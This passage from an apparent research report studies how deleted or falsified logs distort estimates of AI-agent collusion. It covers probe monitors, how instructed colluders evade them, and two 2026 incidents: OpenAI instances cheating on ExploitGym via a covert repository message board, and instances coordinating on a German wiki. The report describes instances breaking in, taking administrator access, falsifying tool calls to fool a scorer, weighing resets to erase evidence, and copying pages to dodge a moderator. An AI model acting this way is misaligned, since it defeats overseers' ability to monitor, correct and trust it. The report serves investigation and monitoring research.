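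Mohsin and Rahman tested how much the probes depended on the instruction by removing it and the private messages from the model's input and recalculating the activations. They also trained a second probe on instances that had all received the same invitation and could choose whether to join, so this decision probe could not succeed by detecting the invitation alone.

| Comparison | Best probe trained on instructed colluders | Decision probe |
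|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Instances free to choose, joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The fall after removing the instruction may be partly because the probes had not been trained on such altered text. But the best probe also flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders received the instruction and never acted on it. The decision probe depended less on the instruction, but it caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

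Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into the model and gave it no instruction to collude. The best probe still distinguished the affected instances from honestly trained ones, with an AUROC of 0.995. But its alarm threshold no longer worked, because it flagged 21% of committees with honestly trained instances and 28% of those with the unmodified model, as well as every committee with the hidden goal.

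Collusion that arises without instructions may be harder to detect. On conversations from another study in which instances had colluded openly without instructions, the probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-based classifier scored 0.89. In a separate test, the probe's detection rate fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers told all instances about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Accuracy measured on instructed colluders may therefore not hold in a real incident.

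### Correcting for detector errors

So far the running example has assumed that every surviving log is classified correctly. Now suppose a detector flags 80% of coordinating logs, its sensitivity, and correctly leaves 95% of innocent logs unflagged, its specificity. It flags 90 of the 900 surviving logs, or 10%. These include both coordinating logs that it caught and innocent ones that it flagged by mistake:

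flagged rate = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)

where q is now the corrected rate among the survivors. Solving for q gives

q = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

or 0.05 / 0.75, which is 6.7%. Ignoring chance variation, 60 of the 900 logs show coordination. The detector caught 48 of them, missed 12 and wrongly flagged 42 innocent logs.

With 10% of all logs deleted, the true rate lies between 0.9 × 6.7% and that figure plus 10 percentage points, or between 6% and 16%. Without the correction, the range would be 9% to 19%. The correction keeps the width the same but reduces the lower limit by a third, because nearly half of the flagged logs are innocent.

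This range assumes that the detector's error rates are the same for the surviving logs as they were in testing. An adversary can break this assumption by deleting the logs the detector would flag and leaving those it would miss. If the error rates instead hold for all 1,000 original logs, the investigator should work out the flagged rate for the complete set before correcting it. The detector would have flagged between none and all of the 100 deleted logs, so the complete flagged rate lies between 9% and 19%. The correction then gives a true rate between 5.3% and 18.7%, so the adversary has raised the upper limit by 2.7 percentage points without deleting more logs.

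Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can matter as much as deletion. Suppose the investigator knows only that the specificity among the surviving logs is between 90% and 100%. At 90%, false alarms explain all 90 flagged logs, and q is zero. At 100%, q is 12.5%. Once the deleted logs are included, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 21.3%. The investigator can no longer conclude that some instances coordinated, which would follow despite any amount of deletion if the classification were perfect.

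The decision probe has the opposite problem, since it misses many cases but raises few false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman measured a 45% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the probe flagged 10% of surviving committees, the corrected collusion rate among them would be 20.5%. If a tenth of all committees' records had been deleted, between 18.4% and 28.4% of all committees would have colluded.

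That calculation depends on a false-alarm rate that may not hold on other tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved another of their probes between the committee task and a software review task, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. If the decision probe's false-alarm rate rose to 4% and its detection rate did not change, the corrected rate among the survivors would be 14.6% instead of 20.5%.

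### A test with deleted AI logs

None of these experiments measures how far an adversary's deletions could distort an estimate of AI collusion. The data-dropping studies used surveys, votes and sports results. Nakamura et al. and Mohsin and Rahman studied AI instances, but did not have an adversary delete the instances' logs.

Mohsin and Rahman's published data would be a convenient place to start. Among instances that were free to choose, 1,802 joined the collusion and 560 refused, so the true rate is 76.3%. An adversary who deleted a tenth of these logs could lower the observed rate to 73.7% by deleting only joiners' logs, or raise it to 84.8% by deleting only refusers' logs. To overturn the conclusion that more than half joined, the adversary would have to delete 1,242 joiners' logs, or 53% of all the logs. The truth is still not perfectly known, because a language model labeled which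 instances had joined, based partly on their messages. In a check of 60 messages, its labels matched the majority view of three people 97% of the time.

Arithmetic is enough to find the worst case when the adversary deletes whole logs and the investigator classifies the rest correctly. An experiment could measure two things that arithmetic cannot: how much accuracy a detector loses when single messages disappear, and which records AI instances would delete if they had the chance. It could work as follows:

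1. Record every run in full and keep a copy that the instances cannot reach.
2. Include runs with colluders, with refusers, with honest coordination and with no special instruction.
3. Assign each run to a random process, a program that looks for the most damaging deletions, or AI instances that want to hide their involvement. Vary the cap on the deleted share, and whether they can delete whole logs or single messages.
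4. Give the surviving logs and the launch register to analysts who do not know who made the deletions, and ask them for an estimate and a range.
5. Compare their answers with the complete copy.

The researchers would report how far each estimate was from the truth, how often the range contained the truth, and the smallest share of records whose deletion overturned a chosen conclusion. They could compare that share with the calculated breakdown share. If the range contained the truth in each of 59 independent runs, they could be 95% confident that it would do so at least 95% of the time under the same conditions.

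Comparing the damage from the AI instances' deletions with the damage from the program's would be especially useful for deciding what kind of adversary to assume. If the instances did much less damage, investigators would have some evidence for assuming a less selective adversary, at least for similar models and tasks. If they did about as much, investigators would have good reason to keep using the worst-case range.

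## Two agent message boards investigated in 2026

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could check one set of records against another, but researchers who studied the German wiki had only the wiki's own records. A volunteer moderator had spent weeks deleting pages from that wiki.

### The Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of instances on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each instance must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the instances to work in isolation, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity in a shared software repository, and turned part of it into a message board.

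Three investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the period from 7 to 13 July. METR worked mainly from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one instance. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files and made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. METR used these sources to count about 1,200 instances on the board and about 700 in the attack.

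Some instances edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, the isolated environments they ran in. This did not affect the investigation, because METR read transcripts that a separate mechanism had recorded. The instances were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would search their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was not running such a check.

### Tracing messages to find missing transcripts

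The first transcripts that OpenAI provided, about 285, covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete they were, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the instance that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR traced only three of those. OpenAI traced six of the same 15 in a more detailed search, so METR had missed half of the possible matches. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

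OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It used a simpler selection rule this time, including every ExploitGym run by either of two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript referred to the board. METR drew another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and identified the likely author of six more, leaving one untraced. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101 messages, so one of the counts is slightly off.) METR concluded that the instances in its enlarged set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. It estimated that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps or ended early.

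A sample of 100 can't support much stronger conclusions than those. If one of the 100 messages is untraced, the 95% interval for the share written by instances outside the set runs from almost zero to 5.4%. For the seven messages without an exact matching action, the interval is 2.9% to 13.9%.

Tracing starts from messages, so it also cannot detect a missing instance that read the board but never wrote on it.

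### How many joined the attack?

By METR's rounded counts, 58% of the instances on the board joined the attack. If 5% of the board's instances are missing from the data, the bound formula widens this to a range of 55% to 60%. If the data had covered only 30% of instances, with the same observed rate, the range would have been 17.5% to 87.5%. The additional transcripts therefore made it possible to conclude that more than half of the instances joined. That conclusion would no longer be guaranteed if 14.3% of instances were missing (the breakdown share), which corresponds to 200 missing instances that used the board but stayed out of the attack.

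The first set could also have misled an investigator who treated it as a fair sample. Because OpenAI had searched for signs of intrusion, the set probably contained too many attackers. If all 285 instances had taken part and belonged to the 1,200 on the board, extrapolating from them would have given a rate of 100%. The worst-case range would have been 24% to 100%, which includes the later figure of 58%.

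The ranges for 5% missing and for 30% coverage treat shares of activity as shares of instances, although the two can differ considerably. The number of instances behind the first 285 transcripts was at most 24% of the number that used the board, yet those transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. The difference could matter more for the last few missing instances. The board held about 63,000 non-file messages, so if 1% were untraced, that would be about 630 messages. If a different unknown instance had written each of them, the board would have had 1,830 instances, and the share that joined the attack could be anywhere from 38% to 73%.

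A large number of unknown authors is unlikely, because OpenAI's second search would have found an instance that mentioned the board once as easily as one that mentioned it hundreds of times. But the search covered only two models, and METR could not exclude a small amount of activity by others.

Classification errors could affect the estimate as much as missing transcripts. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to identify which instances had taken part. If the model identified every participant but also wrongly flagged 10% of non-participants, the corrected participation rate would be 54% instead of 58%. If it wrongly flagged 16.7% of them, the corrected rate would be 50%.

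These error rates are hypothetical, but METR did find mistakes in the model's work. In a search for instances that had considered alerting humans, the model flagged 10 cases, of which only three to six were real. METR also noted that Sol often adopted the point of view of the instances it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators.

### Could instances have erased messages?

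Tracing could not reveal messages already erased from the board, because they could not enter the sample. METR searched the transcripts for attempts to delete or edit messages and found some, but none that succeeded. It also thought the instances had little need or incentive to erase anything. This fits their aim, since the scorer they were guarding against would have read their transcripts, not the board.

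METR could not rule out that messages had been erased before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, instances had gained administrator access to the computer cluster that ran the repository, which probably made deleting messages fairly easy. This happened in the week after the period METR studied, and METR had no transcripts from that week.

Erasing messages would probably have barely affected the count of instances, because an instance whose messages were erased would still have a transcript that referred to the board. It would have affected the count of messages more, and that count is only a minimum. A message would be missing from both sources if somebody erased it from the board and its author's transcript had a gap at the same point. As with capture–recapture, comparing the two sources cannot show how many such messages there were.

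OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the repository during the period. If the 95% refers to the number of messages and files, a count of 70,000 on the board implies a total of at most about 74,000 in the repository. The estimate allows for other boards in the same repository but not for messages erased from this one. Instances also shared files through outside services, although METR's searches suggest this was a small part of the total.

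On 6 July, after a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy. OpenAI says this erased all the messages on an earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date, which shows an instance discovering on 26 June that others were already exchanging messages. This establishes that coordination had begun by then, but not how many instances were involved.

### Falsified entries and resets

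At least 96 transcripts, or 7%, contained falsified tool calls. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher, because its search missed at least one case that it had found by other means. The instances were testing ways to deceive the scorer, and their preparations remained visible in the transcripts. They were not trying to hide the attack from the scorer, so the false entries probably had little effect on the count of instances that joined it.

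A worst-case calculation can't rely on that motive. If METR wrongly counted all 96 instances as attackers, 604 of the 1,200 took part, and if it wrongly left them all out, 796 did. The table combines this possible error with missing instances.

| Assumption | Share of instances on the board that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| Complete data and no errors | 58% |
| 5% of instances missing | 55% to 60% |
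| 96 transcripts possibly misclassified | 50% to 66% |
| Both | 48% to 68% |

In the worst case, every falsified transcript produced the same error and every missing instance stayed out of the attack. METR's data would then no longer establish that more than half joined. METR described the falsified entries as small and obvious, which makes this case hard to believe, but that description covers only the tampering METR detected.

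Container resets caused a different kind of loss, because each one returned an instance to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the instances did after reaching the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from this lost activity, and they were still on the board but no longer in the transcript. Both had the same author, which later noticed messages on the board that it did not remember sending.

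Some instances considered triggering a reset to remove evidence of cheating. METR saw no successful attempt and was fairly confident that none had succeeded by 13 July. It acknowledged that a successful reset might have removed the evidence that anyone had caused it.

### Who chose the evidence

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports criticism of the limits OpenAI placed on the investigation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and excluded a separate compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that an independent investigation was impossible on those terms. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on AI companies for continued access.

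The message tracing partly addresses this criticism. METR used it to show that the first set of transcripts was badly incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. But OpenAI provided both the transcripts and the copy of the board, so comparing them could not reveal anything missing from both. METR noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that there was none.

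### The German wiki and its moderator

The Nightingale Collective, the group of researchers behind collusion.wiki, published its account of the second board on 4 September 2026. OpenAI instances working on timed web research tasks had posted answers for one another on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki about programming. The researchers' only evidence was the posts. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), they sometimes had to make educated guesses. One was that the instances came from OpenAI, which the company later confirmed.

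A moderator deleted most of the posts to clear away spam, and the instances tried to save them. Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Instances began posting large collections of links on 24 May, and the moderator noticed on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. By 19 June, the instances had detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

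These deletions were far from random, although the moderator was not trying to mislead an investigator. The moderator mostly removed pages the instances had used to communicate, so an analyst who counted only the pages still visible on the wiki would have underestimated the coordination.

The wiki's software had kept old versions of many deleted pages and a log of the deletions. In the October preprint *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed the data that Nightingale had released, including 14,591 revisions (saved versions of pages) and 5,217 deletion events.

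At first, Murtuza could not match any deletions to a page with surviving revisions because two files recorded page names differently. Correcting this produced 3,969 matches. An investigator who had accepted the first result might have concluded that the contents of every deleted page were lost.

The other 1,248 deletion events roughly cap the number of pages that disappeared completely. The main analysis has 4,027 surviving pages, so if each event refers to a different lost page, at most 24% of the pages are missing. This cap holds only if the deletion log is complete. The real figure is probably much lower, because the moderator could delete the same page more than once and some names may still not match. Nightingale reported that only a few pages could not be recovered.

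For 62 revisions, the deletion log also directly links a recreated page to the deletion that preceded it. Agents using 53 names made these revisions, while a single identity made all the deletions, as expected if one moderator deleted the pages. This is good evidence that agents under many names persisted after deletion, but it does not show that they agreed to do so.

Murtuza also found that pages received about 0.6 fewer edits on average in the week after a deletion than in the week before. The difference was highly significant, and he takes it as a sign that deletion discouraged further activity. But a moderator is likely to delete pages that have just been busy, and such pages often become quieter anyway. Almost all activity also stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the instances down. Without a comparison group of similar pages that the moderator left alone, it is unclear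 how much of the fall the deletions caused.

### How many posts, and how many instances?

Published counts of the wiki activity disagree. Ars Technica gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names, while Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports nearly 17,000 agent edits, about 98.5% of them from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Murtuza's main analysis covers 13,692 agent revisions under 3,102 names. The differences may reflect different definitions of a post or an agent as well as missing data.

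The number of names also doesn't show how many instances there were, because one instance could have used several names and several instances could have shared a name. Nobody outside OpenAI has a launch register for the run, so there is no known total to compare with the number of instances that used the wiki.

If the total of 18,000 posts is correct, between 24% and 48% of them were communication between agents. Murtuza classified 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of those he analysed, as such communication. The lower figure is the share if none of the 4,308 posts outside his analysis were communication, and the upper figure is the share if all of them were. Both figures depend on treating posts and revisions as the same unit and on Murtuza having classified every revision correctly.

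The second assumption is doubtful, because the result depends heavily on the choice of keywords. Murtuza's first list contained general words such as "message" and "reply", and it identified only 33 revisions. After reading samples of the text, he added terms the agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort", which raised the count about 130-fold. He checked 132 of the flagged revisions and found at least one of the stronger terms in each, so the search did not depend only on its weakest terms. The check did not establish how many messages the search missed or whether every flagged revision was addressed to another agent.

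### A test that could give only one answer

Murtuza also tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page at around the same time. His corrected test works as follows:

1. List every pair of revisions made to the same page within 24 hours of each other, without looking at who made them.
2. Count the pairs in which the two revisions came from different agents.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among the revisions 2,000 times and repeat the count each time.
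4. Compare the real count with the shuffled ones.

The real count should be unusually high if agents followed one another onto pages more often than chance would predict, and unusually low if each agent tended to make several edits in a row.

In his original version, Murtuza accidentally removed every pair of revisions by the same author before running the test, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. Shuffling the names could only lower that number, by giving both revisions in some pairs the same author. The test was therefore certain to find apparent coordination, whatever the agents had done. It gave a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest that a one-sided test with 2,000 shuffles can produce. Murtuza noticed the error because the number of pairs from different agents equaled the total number of pairs.

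The corrected test reversed the result. It used 606 agents with at least five edits each and found 27,162 pairs. Of these, 24,052 (88.6%) came from different agents, but shuffling produced an even higher share. If the 606 agents had all made the same number of edits, about 40 pairs would have had the same author by chance, compared with 3,110 in the real data. The main pattern was single agents editing the same page several times in a row, often to build long lists of links.

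This result held when Murtuza included agents with fewer edits and when he restricted the test to those with at least ten. The agents' posts contain direct evidence that they passed information to one another, and Murtuza accepts that they did so often, so the result does not show that they worked alone. The test can easily miss coordination. With hundreds of agents, nearly every shuffled pair already has two different authors, which leaves little room for coordination to raise the number. The test would also miss an agent that read another's answer without editing the page.

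### Eight pages with most of the pairs

The corrected test left out eight pages that almost every agent used, such as the front page and a page for trying out edits. The busiest of them had 2,327 revisions by agents under 342 names. The eight pages were only 0.3% of the 2,655 in the comparison, but excluding them reduced the number of pairs by 95%, from 556,513 to 27,162. As with deleted instances, losing a small share of the records can remove a large share of the possible pairs.

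Murtuza had a good reason to exclude these pages from the test. Two agents might both edit the front page because it was the first page they found, so including it could make unrelated visits look like coordination. But he first excluded the pages from his whole analysis, including his counts of communication. This removed a page that was almost certainly the front page, which agents had vandalised and the moderator had restored at least nine times. He later put the pages back for everything except the network and clustering analyses.

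Eight pages accounted for 95% of the pairs. Murtuza calculated the share of pairs that came from different agents, which was 95.2% with those pages and 88.6% without them. If an adversary had erased the pages, an analyst who did not know they had existed could not have made this comparison.

### Other sites

The instances communicated in several places, including the wiki. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), a member of Nightingale says the new findings point to activity before and after the period covered in the group's original report. The findings include more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites and nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

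Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, and Nightingale had added 10 to its report. Most of the finds were small, and many lacked independent confirmation. Volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company, so some of the activity may have come from other developers' agents.

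These finds add only slightly to the known volume of communication, but they show that even a complete history of DSEWiki would not include all of the instances' coordination. The search was also biased toward instances that kept the same habits, because one researcher gave an AI agent the names and phrases that instances had used on the wiki and told it to look for them elsewhere. This method would probably miss instances that communicated in a different style or on sites closed to the public.

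### Which conclusions survive

The two boards lost records for different reasons and left different evidence of the losses.

| | Hugging Face board | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Who removed or falsified records | OpenAI replaced an earlier board, resets wiped recent activity, and instances falsified some transcript entries | A volunteer moderator deleted pages |
| Evidence of the loss | Board messages with no matching action in a transcript | A log of 5,217 deletions and links to recreated pages |
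| Independent check | About 1,300 transcripts | None released |
| Largest remaining gap | Possible erasures before 20 July | The number of instances and activity on other sites |

Genuine messages from both boards show that instances coordinated without permission, so that claim holds however many other records were deleted. The claim that more than half of the instances on the Hugging Face board joined the attack would still hold if 5% or even 14% of instances were missing, but not under every combination of missing and misclassified transcripts. Showing that nobody erased messages from the board would require evidence from the week of 13 to 20 July.

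Investigators can give minimum counts of the wiki's posts and recreated pages, but not the share of OpenAI's instances that coordinated. Deleted pages were recreated under 53 names, but these may not correspond to 53 separate instances. The public data refer to raw log files that Nightingale did not release, so outsiders cannot check whether the published revisions and deletion events match the original records.
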